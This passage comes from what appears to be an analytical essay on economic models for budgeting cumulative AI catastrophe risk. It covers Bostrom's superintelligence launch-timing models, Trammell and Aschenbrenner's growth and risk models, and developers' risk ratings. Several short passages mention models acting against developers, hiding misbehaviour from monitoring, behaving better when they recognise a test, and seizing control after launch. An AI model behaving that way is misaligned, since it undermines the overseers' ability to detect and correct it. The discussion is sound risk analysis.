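In the logarithmic case, safety research does not change the schedule of risk. The society still takes a 0.30 per cent risk in the first year and half that in year 23. By then each unit of risk yields ten times as much progress, so yearly progress is five times as high as in the first year.

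At σ = 2, the society spends its allowance much sooner than it would if k were constant. Later generations will be able to make plenty of progress with very little risk and would gain little from further progress, so people alive now need the allowance most, while progress is still dangerous.

At σ = 0.5, the planner would like to raise yearly risk forever. A finite allowance doesn't permit this, so the planner keeps postponing risk, and there is no best plan unless an end date is set. With an end date 50 years away, yearly risk would start at 0.06 per cent and finish at 0.46 per cent, and half of the allowance would still be unused after 36 years.

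Resource economists call a fall in k resource-saving technical change, as when a new engine burns less fuel per mile. In 1974 Joseph Stiglitz modeled an economy that depends on a finite resource. In his model, consumption per person can hold steady forever while the population grows if the rate of technical change, divided by the rate of population growth, is at least as large as the resource's share of output. With logarithmic utility and a constant population, faster technical change does not affect the share of the remaining stock that people use each year in the long run, as in the table.

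A risk allowance can support endless progress in the same way. If k never fell, any steady pace of progress would eventually use up the allowance. If k falls by 10 per cent a year, a society that starts with a risk of 1 per cent a year can keep up a steady pace forever, because the yearly risks add up to exactly 0.10.

### When the benefits last

The formula above assumes that each year's progress brings benefits only in that year. If the benefits last, as a cure's do, the best plan changes completely.

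The earlier project uses two units of risk, at a price of $100 billion each, and brings a benefit of $300 billion. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $300 billion is the present value of $9 billion a year forever. If the benefit takes this form, the society loses $9 billion by delaying the project for a year. But the project would then need 10 per cent less risk, which saves 0.2 units of the allowance, worth $20 billion. The society should therefore wait, even though the project's benefit exceeds the $200 billion price of its risk.

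The saving from delaying another year shrinks by 7 per cent a year, because k falls by 10 per cent while the price of risk rises by 3 per cent. It falls to $9 billion after about eleven years, and the society should then go ahead.

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let V be the value, at a given date, of all the later benefits from one more unit of progress, and let μ be the scarcity rent at that date. While the society is making progress, V must equal kμ, the cost of the risk that the unit uses. Over the next year, V grows by ρV minus the benefit that people receive during the year, while kμ grows at ρ − θ. The two can stay equal only if

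yearly benefit of having a unit of progress now = θkμ

The right-hand side changes at a rate of ρ − θ a year, so it falls if θ exceeds ρ. The society can then keep adding progress with smaller and smaller yearly benefits. If θ is no higher than ρ and benefits are not growing, the right-hand side never falls. Later dates are then no better for further progress than the present, so the society should spend the whole allowance at once. If benefits grow at rate g, gradual progress requires θ + g to exceed ρ.

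Even when θ is higher than ρ, the best plan starts with a jump. If the yearly benefit is logarithmic in total progress, A, a society that starts with no progress should immediately spend a share ρ/θ of the allowance, then spend the rest at a rate that falls by 3 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk per unit (θ) | Risk taken at once | Risk left for later years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% or less | 10.0% | none |
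| 4% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 8.5% |

In the base case, progress is spread smoothly over time because returns diminish within each year. When benefits last, people still enjoy all earlier discoveries in a year without new progress. Spreading progress out then only delays it, so the one remaining reason to wait is that k, the risk per unit of progress, is falling.

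The jump is an extreme result. A society that already has advanced AI starts partway up the curve, so it would make a smaller jump or wait before taking any risk. Hospitals and firms also need time to absorb new capabilities. The earlier example of cures that keep helping people included this bottleneck, so its best plan started early but stayed gradual. If AI removes the bottleneck, the best plan depends almost entirely on how θ compares with ρ.

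### Choosing a single launch date

The rule for lasting benefits leaves out the danger that a catastrophe would destroy benefits already gained. Models of when to launch superintelligence include this danger but simplify by treating all the risk as a single step.

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist version in which the only goal is humanity's survival. Before the launch, humanity faces a constant yearly hazard from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. A successful launch ends that hazard, and a failed one kills everyone. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the yearly hazard.

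If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the acceptable launch risk is about 1 per cent. At that level, another year of safety work would lower the launch risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same amount of background risk that waiting the year would add. Starting from a launch risk of 50 per cent, humanity would wait 39 years before launching.

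A government that fears for its own survival would launch sooner. If it faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it would accept a launch risk of up to 9 per cent. Better safety can then backfire. A published technique that cuts the launch risk from 12 to 8 per cent would lead this government to launch at once, although the risk is still eight times the acceptable level for humanity as a whole.

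Bostrom's own model has nearly the same structure, but it counts the life-years of people now alive, so the relevant background hazard is ordinary death. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, compared with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction. This difference alone raises the acceptable launch risk from 1 to 19 per cent when safety improves by 10 per cent a year. At 19 per cent, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year. A launch would have saved most of them, so the loss from waiting is also about two points.

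Bostrom's better-known threshold of 97 per cent comes from a narrower comparison between launching immediately and never launching. It assumes that success would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In an online reply to critics, Bostrom wrote that the 97 per cent figure concerns only average life expectancy and does not show that such a risk is "acceptable".

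When waiting makes the launch safer, the threshold depends on how fast safety work proceeds. The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the launch risks follow from his formula. Only the last column includes discounting.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Wait from 50% at a 3% discount rate |
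|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 142 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at rates in between. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, the work is nearly finished within two years. If it falls by 0.1 per cent a year, waiting barely reduces the risk while people keep dying. A society that launches early because safety work is fast accepts a risk of 1 per cent, but one that launches early because safety work is very slow accepts a risk of up to 93 per cent.

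### Why discounting can delay a launch

In Bostrom's basic model, a higher discount rate delays the launch, whereas with a fixed allowance and benefits that do not last, it always brings risk forward. Most of the gain from a successful launch is years that people would live centuries from now, and discounting makes those years worth much less. The years that a failed launch would take from people in the near future keep most of their value. A discount rate of 3 per cent therefore lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

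The effect reverses if life after a successful launch is also much better. An impatient planner then dislikes delay because it postpones a large improvement that would begin immediately. If life would be ten times as good, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 9.1 years without discounting, and a discount rate of 3 per cent shortens the wait to 4.1 years.

Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less when they already expect many. They are somewhat more cautious, but the risk at which they launch hardly changes. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, they still launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 per cent, assuming a discount rate of 3 per cent and life twice as good after the launch.

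### What an allowance would add

None of these models limits total risk, but a limit is simple to add. In the case without discounting, where the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching at 19 per cent would use 0.21 of cumulative hazard, about twice an allowance of 0.10. To stay within the allowance, the society would have to wait about six years longer, until the risk fell to 9.5 per cent.

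Under Bostrom's formula, the extra wait lowers average remaining life expectancy by 5 per cent, from about 910 to 868 years. Twelve more people in every hundred would die before the launch, but the wait would nearly halve the chance that the launch kills everyone. Moving the launch a few years from the best date reduces average life expectancy very little. A limit that looks severe beside a 97 per cent threshold therefore sacrifices fairly little life expectancy once safety is improving at a reasonable speed.

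If safety improved by only 1 per cent a year, the society would need 165 years to bring the risk down from 50 to 9.5 per cent, and nearly everyone alive today would die before then.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A constant rate of safety progress is convenient to assume but unlikely. Bostrom expects a burst of progress after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with safety work. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would slow again.

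In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause after building AGI lasts 1.3 years. If society could also choose when to build it, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

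The advice assumes that all the danger comes at launch. If building the system or using it inside a company is also risky, rushing to that stage uses part of the allowance when k is highest. The advice also assumes that somebody can enforce the pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so a single company could pause only briefly before a competitor caught up. He lists many ways a government pause could go wrong, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes or by becoming permanent.

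### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the model gives no weight to future generations and very little to what people actually want. Someone may care about humanity's future for its own sake, or refuse to gamble everyone's life on a chance of living to 1,000. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe for that chance.

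Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and argues that an old person's wish to protect grandchildren roughly cancels a young person's wish to save parents. Haggstrom points out that both wishes concern people who are already alive. In reply to similar objections from other readers, Bostrom said that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to work out its implications separately. He had planned a companion analysis that would count future people.

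One reader tested how much that omission matters by altering Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk falls from about 19 per cent to about 6. In the undiscounted version of the model, every launch came at least four years later. Anyone who gives future generations even modest weight should therefore reject the shortest waiting times.

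Another objection builds on Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom can also represent the expected share of people who die. The go/no-go calculation then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a launch that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, though it is arguably better than the first because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that his later models include some of what the simple one leaves out, and that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a risky technology, even if the numbers match. The point about killing is fair, but it does not explain why the comparison should give no weight to humanity's survival.

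Haggstrom also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a surgeon can explain the odds of an operation without deciding for the patient. The comparison is weaker here than he suggests, since a patient can refuse an operation even if other patients agree to it.

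Some critics think Bostrom neglects other ways to save lives. He agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait much longer. If the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90 per cent, people would face no more risk of death during 50 years of extra safety work than they now face in less than ten years of waiting. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and says only that technical progress has been slow so far.

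A society using the basic model would not postpone the launch forever. The threshold stays the same while the launch risk keeps falling, so each year's calculation gives the same launch date. This answers a reader who worried that postponement would be endless because the people alive next year would also have 40 years left and would reach the same conclusion. Endless postponement is possible only if safety stops improving or the decision-makers' preferences change. Bostrom warns of a case in which the people in charge are always healthy and lose little by waiting.

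### Whether AI is becoming safer per unit of progress

All of this depends on θ, which recent evidence about risk does not measure directly. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes the most detailed series of official risk ratings. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

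In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company rated the risk from automated research and development "low" with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

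A higher rating means that total risk has risen, or that the company now thinks it was higher all along. It does not necessarily mean that k has risen, because yearly risk is h = k × a, which can increase while k falls if progress speeds up enough.

Progress has sped up. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the organisation's 2026 estimates, the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months rather than the seven METR had previously estimated. If each doubling counts as one unit of progress, developers now make 3.3 units a year instead of 1.7, so the risk per unit would have to fall by almost half to keep yearly risk constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities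 accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The choice of unit matters just as much. Suppose the danger from AI tripled in a year in which the time horizon grew tenfold. Risk per hour of time horizon would have fallen by 70 per cent. But if the danger grew at a steady percentage rate, each doubling of the time horizon would have added more danger than the one before. Both measures are valid, so a fall in k proves nothing by itself, and a planner has to measure the benefits of progress in the same unit as the risk.

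The ratings may also have changed because Anthropic learned more about risks that already existed. The August report disclosed that a gap in a safety filter had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led the company to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. The company's case on misalignment relies heavily on the claim that models cannot yet hide bad behaviour from its monitoring. If they cannot, seeing no severe misbehaviour is evidence that there is none, but that evidence weakens as models become more capable. Even before the August report, an outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

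In the formulas, θ is the rate at which risk falls when developers take the same step a year later. Even a reliable series of ratings would not measure it, because the ratings would compare different steps. The next model may be more dangerous than the last because it is more capable, even if safety methods have improved greatly. In Gan's scenario, where most of the danger comes in the final months, risk per unit rises steeply as development proceeds. Waiting would still help if a year of research made those final steps safer.

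Developers could estimate θ more closely by holding capability fixed. They could retrain a model of last year's ability with this year's safety methods, run the same tests on both versions and compare how often each fails. The comparison would be imperfect, since failures in tests are not catastrophes and a model may behave better when it recognises a test, but it would help show how fast the risk of the same step is falling. If benefits are lasting but not growing and the discount rate is 3 per cent, saving part of the allowance makes sense only if that risk falls by more than 3 per cent a year.

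## Growth models in which faster progress lowers total risk

In the plans so far, a year without AI progress uses none of the allowance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead study a world in which such a year still carries risk, because existing technology could destroy humanity. They conclude that anyone who wants humanity to survive should usually want faster technological progress. Their argument is stronger for state risk, which comes from existing technology, than for transition risk, which comes from new advances.

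### Standing still also uses the allowance

Suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there. If a society makes a units of progress a year, each unit takes 1/a years, so

H = ∫ h(A)/a dA

Doubling the speed of progress at every level halves the total risk. In the following invented example, a society has to pass through five stages and is safe afterwards.

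| Stage | Risk per year | Risk at 10 years per stage | Risk at 5 years per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Total | | 11.5% | 5.75% |

The slower society exceeds an allowance of 0.10, while the faster one uses little more than half of it. If the slower society stopped permanently at stage 3, it would use up the rest of its allowance in 12 years.

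The faster society takes on more risk at first because it reaches the dangerous stages sooner. After ten years it has accumulated 2 percentage points of risk, compared with 1 for the slower society. The slower society's total overtakes it in year 23. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides from January 2025 that people who care only about the next two decades therefore have a reason to slow progress down. This reverses the usual view that concern for distant generations is the main reason to go slowly.

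The argument works only if the hazard rate adds up to a finite total over time. If the rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and the speed of progress affects only when it happens. Faster progress can then shorten a society's expected survival. A society that stopped advancing at a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that rushed to a permanent 0.5 per cent could expect only 200.

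Stopping technological progress for good also makes a catastrophe certain if the current level of technology carries any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again, and if the world were set back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

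A reader of the original argument objected, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, that speeding through the danger probably stops making sense if the peak ahead is high enough. Over an unlimited future with only state risk, the height of the peak makes no difference, because a society that stops below it still faces some hazard forever. The objection is right, though, for a government whose risk limit covers only the next century. If today's hazard were 0.01 per cent a year, stopping now would add 1 percentage point of risk over the century, while passing through the later stages would add more than 5. At 0.1 per cent a year, stopping would add 10 points, and continuing would be safer.

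### Rich societies buy more safety

The table simply assumes that safety lies beyond stage 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect it. Technology determines how much a society could consume. A planner lets people consume a share x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. The hazard rate is

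h = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. A 1 per cent advance in technology raises the hazard by about α per cent, and giving up 1 per cent of consumption lowers it by about β per cent. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption constant and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and so does the hazard. The model requires β to be greater than α, so that growth can always buy safety in this way.

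A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because its people need that consumption badly and the future they would protect is not yet worth much to them. The hazard therefore rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Eventually the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once it can afford to clean up.

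Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Once the planner is paying for safety, the last bit of consumption given up must cost as much wellbeing as it saves. With C for consumption and v for the value of survival, this means that

C^(1−γ) = β × h × v

If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while v approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must shrink too. At γ = 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption eventually halves the hazard. If consumption grows exponentially, the yearly risks add up to a finite total and humanity may survive indefinitely.

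With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the left side stays constant and v grows steadily, so the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival. The risk between years 200 and 400 is as large as that between years 100 and 200, and each further doubling of time adds the same amount. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1, whatever the discount rate. A high γ leads the planner to spend on safety while progress continues, whereas in Jones's stopping model it leads the planner to halt AI early.

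Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful before it arrives. If they expect to be much richer, they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption to protect it. With the values in the main example, however, a catastrophe is certain unless technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth meets this condition, but linear growth does not.

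An earlier model by Aschenbrenner, which divides workers and researchers between consumption and safety, leads to similar conclusions. In this model, it may be impossible to avoid a catastrophe if risk rises much faster with the size of the economy than safety work can reduce it.

### A 65 per cent chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the policy model from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the discount rate and the growth rate of technology at 2 per cent a year and γ at 1.5. They choose the other values so that the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year in 2024, the figure from the Stern Review, and peaks in about 2049. The peak hazard is roughly 0.18 per cent a year.

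From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43, more than four times an allowance of 0.10. The cumulative hazard would pass 0.10 in about 2090 and keep rising. A policy that is best for a planner with ordinary economic preferences can therefore far exceed the allowance, even though it eventually leads to safety.

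They then suppose that technology leaps ahead by ten years overnight. The world skips the next ten years' hazard, which totals 0.011, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. The skipped hazard equals about a ninth of an allowance of 0.10. A real acceleration over the same stretch of technology would avoid less hazard, because people would still spend some time at the levels the leap skips.

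A permanent acceleration has a much larger effect. If technology grew by 30 per cent a year instead of 2, the world would spend a fifteenth as long at each level, and total risk would fall from 0.43 to less than 0.03, well within the allowance. But this calculation assumes that governments could also tighten their safety policies fifteen times as fast, and that speed itself adds no danger.

β is the least certain parameter in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a value of 2 partly to make their graph clear. In an appendix, they derive a much higher value from an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade from 1.85 per cent to at most 1.75 per cent. That spending is 0.06 per cent of world consumption and would cut the risk by about 5 per cent, which implies a β of at least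 87. If β is 87, giving up 1 per cent of consumption lowers the hazard by 58 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if β is 2.

Safety that cheap would be good news, but it would also mean that governments are far from following the best policy. With β at 87 and the other values unchanged, the planner would already have been paying for safety in 1949. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think the true sacrifice was much larger, because the estimate leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even so, the higher β is, the harder it is to believe that governments will respond to growing wealth as the planner does.

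They also compare growth with patience, and find that permanently raising the level of technology can reduce risk on a similar scale to lowering the discount rate. With the values in their simulation, though, lowering the discount rate has a larger effect. Late in the simulation, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard by 13 per cent, while halving the discount rate lowers it by 43 per cent.

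### When the danger comes from the speed of change

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress, a, as well as its level:

h = c × A^α × a^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how sharply the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed therefore multiplies the total risk of a given stretch of progress by 2^(ζ−1), which lowers the risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

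When ζ = 1, speed does not change total risk. Jones's model has ζ = 1, and so do the earlier plans for spending an allowance, because they hold k, the risk per unit of progress, constant at every speed. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles k, so a programme that would have used 0.10 of cumulative hazard uses 0.20.

A planner who is already paying for safety responds to the extra danger by paying more. A brief acceleration then lowers the total as long as

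ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. It rises with β because giving up the same amount of consumption then produces more safety. A higher γ lowers it because cuts in consumption quickly become painful, so the planner responds less to the new danger. Until the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, the threshold remains 1.

The next table applies these formulas to a brief doubling of speed, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5. The last column shows how much further the planner cuts consumption while the acceleration lasts.

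| ζ | Change in total risk without a policy response | Change with the best policy response | Further cut in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% | 13% |
| 1 | none | −43% | 24% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −38% | 34% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% | 43% |

At ζ = 2, total risk falls by a third instead of doubling, but only because the planner cuts everyone's consumption by 43 per cent. Few voters would accept that cut for the sake of faster technology. If β were 87, a cut of less than 2 per cent would be enough, so the practical value of this result depends heavily on how much safety costs.

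Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates the advantage of taking several risks at once, because it assumes that one sacrifice protects against every current danger. This is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which can reveal an outbreak from any laboratory, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. AI safety work includes both kinds of protection. A method for detecting deception might work on many models, but testers have to examine each new model separately.

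If all risk is transitional, stopping completely is safer than any speed, because society never faces the dangers of the levels it does not reach. If society keeps advancing, going faster may be safer than going slowly, because speed can reduce the risk of passing through a level, though not eliminate it.

### The safest speed when both kinds of risk exist

In their December 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate the result in terms of the growth rate that minimises total risk, which they find is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both prosperity and the chance of survival. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, the safest rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

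A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows what this implies for an allowance. Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and the world becomes safe after 20 more years of progress at the current speed. Development at that speed adds a further 0.4 per cent a year, and this added hazard rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2).

| Speed (current = 1) | Years until safety | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
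|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 1% | 16% | 17% |

When ζ is 2, the safest speed is the one at which the two kinds of hazard are equal, which here is half the current speed. Stopping altogether would use up an allowance of 0.10 in a century without bringing safety any closer. If development added only 0.025 per cent of risk a year at the current speed, the safest speed would be twice the current one.

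A safest speed above zero therefore does not mean that the current speed is too low. 2PM overlooks this when it concludes from the paper that slowing progress usually raises total risk and that risk has to be "outrun". In the table, following that advice would raise total risk from 10 to 17 per cent.

### Safety that takes time

The case for speed also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and inversely proportional to the square of time, because safety measures improve over time regardless of technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If technology grows faster than linearly, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

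Faster growth raises total risk well before that point. If total risk is 0.10 when technology grows as t^0.5, it is 0.25 at t^0.8 and 0.50 at t^0.9. In both faster cases, technology is more dangerous at every date than at the slower pace, and safety measures have not caught up.

The earlier calculations with a falling k also assume that safety improves with calendar time. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is over whether it does. Treaties, new regulators and long-term studies of how AI affects its users take years to produce results, so a pause would give them time to catch up. Other safety work needs more capable models, so a pause would delay it along with the danger.

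Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up some technologies and holding back others may do more good than changing the pace of all of them. Their example is supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that even a few years of such selective development could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

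Speeding up AI alone is not a balanced acceleration, so the main result does not apply to it directly. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 paper in the newsletter Faster, please!, overlooks this when it suggests that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. The article also says little about how much regulation the argument requires. In the policy model, growth makes the world safer mainly because it leads to severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly reject using their result as an argument against regulating risky technology.

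These models also assume that the planner chooses the best policy. A sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. The planner may be impatient but still counts the danger to everyone. A company or government that bears only part of the loss would start paying for safety too late and spend too little on it. Growth would then bring dangerous technologies sooner without enough protection.

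### Is the danger temporary?

These models depend on what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends if humanity survives it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that we are living in one. He points out that people who believe current risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful.

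He also shows that safety work today has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the period and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 160 extra centuries of human life. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three centuries.

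Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument that the period of danger is temporary, but he has several doubts about Aschenbrenner's earlier version. In that model, risk comes from consumption, but the dangers that worry people most, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from advances in technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. And governments may spend far too little on safety, because safety is a global public good and each country would prefer others to pay for it.

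In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe their new model is robust to his criticism. It does address the first doubt, because the hazard rises directly with technology unless people make sacrifices. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, an online analysis of the older model, defends the original assumption by arguing that an idea in a research report does no direct damage until somebody uses it.

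The other doubts remain. The condition that β exceeds α means that a richer society can always buy more safety, which Thorstad's asteroid example gives us reason to question. If the condition fails, no policy can prevent a catastrophe unless consumption falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the problem of underspending but do not model it.

Another difficulty is how slowly risk falls. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad argued that survival requires risk to fall quickly and indefinitely, and that Aschenbrenner had explained only why it might keep falling. The newer model does produce a rate of decline, but it is slow, eventually 0.4 per cent a year in the main simulation. The hazard takes roughly a century after its peak to return to today's level, and about 1,800 years to reach the 0.01 per cent per century in Thorstad's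 example. In another version of the model, where society protects itself with layers of independent safeguards, the hazard eventually falls by 1 per cent a year, which would still take many centuries to reach that level.

These timescales fit AI poorly. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the first draft, asked why the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI think in terms of 20 to 100. If the decisive steps in AI come within a decade or two, societies may face them long before growing wealth has made people much more careful. AI could also speed up growth enough to shorten the whole rise and fall in risk, but the hazard would then also rise faster to its peak. Thorstad leaves open the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the remaining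 risks.

### Which kind of risk AI poses

Trammell and Aschenbrenner list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. An example would be a system that might try to seize control soon after its launch. If it turns out to be harmless, that particular danger is over, and continuing to use the system adds little risk.

Misuse is closer to state risk, because the danger lasts until defences such as vaccines and screening catch up. Hidden flaws, such as the gap in Anthropic's safety filter, combine both kinds of risk, since they arrive with a new system but have more chances to cause harm the longer people use it.

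The timing of serious incidents would help to show which kind of risk is larger. If near misses cluster in the weeks after a release and then become rare, most of the risk is probably transitional. If they continue at a steady rate while people use the same models, it is mostly state risk. Developers could also check whether each release caused more incidents when releases came close together than when they were further apart. If so, ζ would probably be above 1.

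Such records would need careful interpretation, because a popular model produces more incidents simply by having more users, and companies that look harder for problems find more of them. The worst case would also be the hardest to detect in advance, because an AI system capable of taking control might cause no near misses before it tried.

The distinction affects how much of an allowance a government can plan to spend. If existing AI carries a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year and good defences are 20 years away, 2 of the 10 percentage points are committed before anyone builds a new system, which leaves 8 for further progress. If faster work produced the defences in ten years instead of 20, developers could take one more percentage point of risk without exceeding the total.

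## Spending when the remaining allowance is uncertain

The plans so far assume that officials know how much of the allowance is left. They may be unsure both how large a total society should tolerate and how much of it AI activity has already used. A government can settle the size of the total by choosing R, as COSPAR did for Mars. Past use is then the more important unknown, because no decision can settle it. In the five-year ledger, the society had recorded spending of 0.075 from an allowance of 0.10. If the true hazard was a third higher than recorded, the society had already used the whole allowance.

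### Eating a cake of unknown size

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. According to *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005), Kemp found that the best rate of use need not fall over time, whereas it does fall when the owner knows the size of the stock and discounts the future. In *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* (Loury, 1978), the planner starts with a probability for each possible size and learns only by using the resource. After extracting each unit, the planner knows that the original stock was at least as large as the total extracted so far.

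*Resource Extraction under Uncertainty* (2016), a University of Oslo lecture note, explains Loury's rule for the best plan. A unit saved today lets people use the resource slightly longer at the end, so it brings the average benefit per unit at that time rather than the marginal benefit. The planner should use a unit now only if its marginal benefit is at least as large as this later gain, discounted and averaged over the possible dates when the stock runs out.

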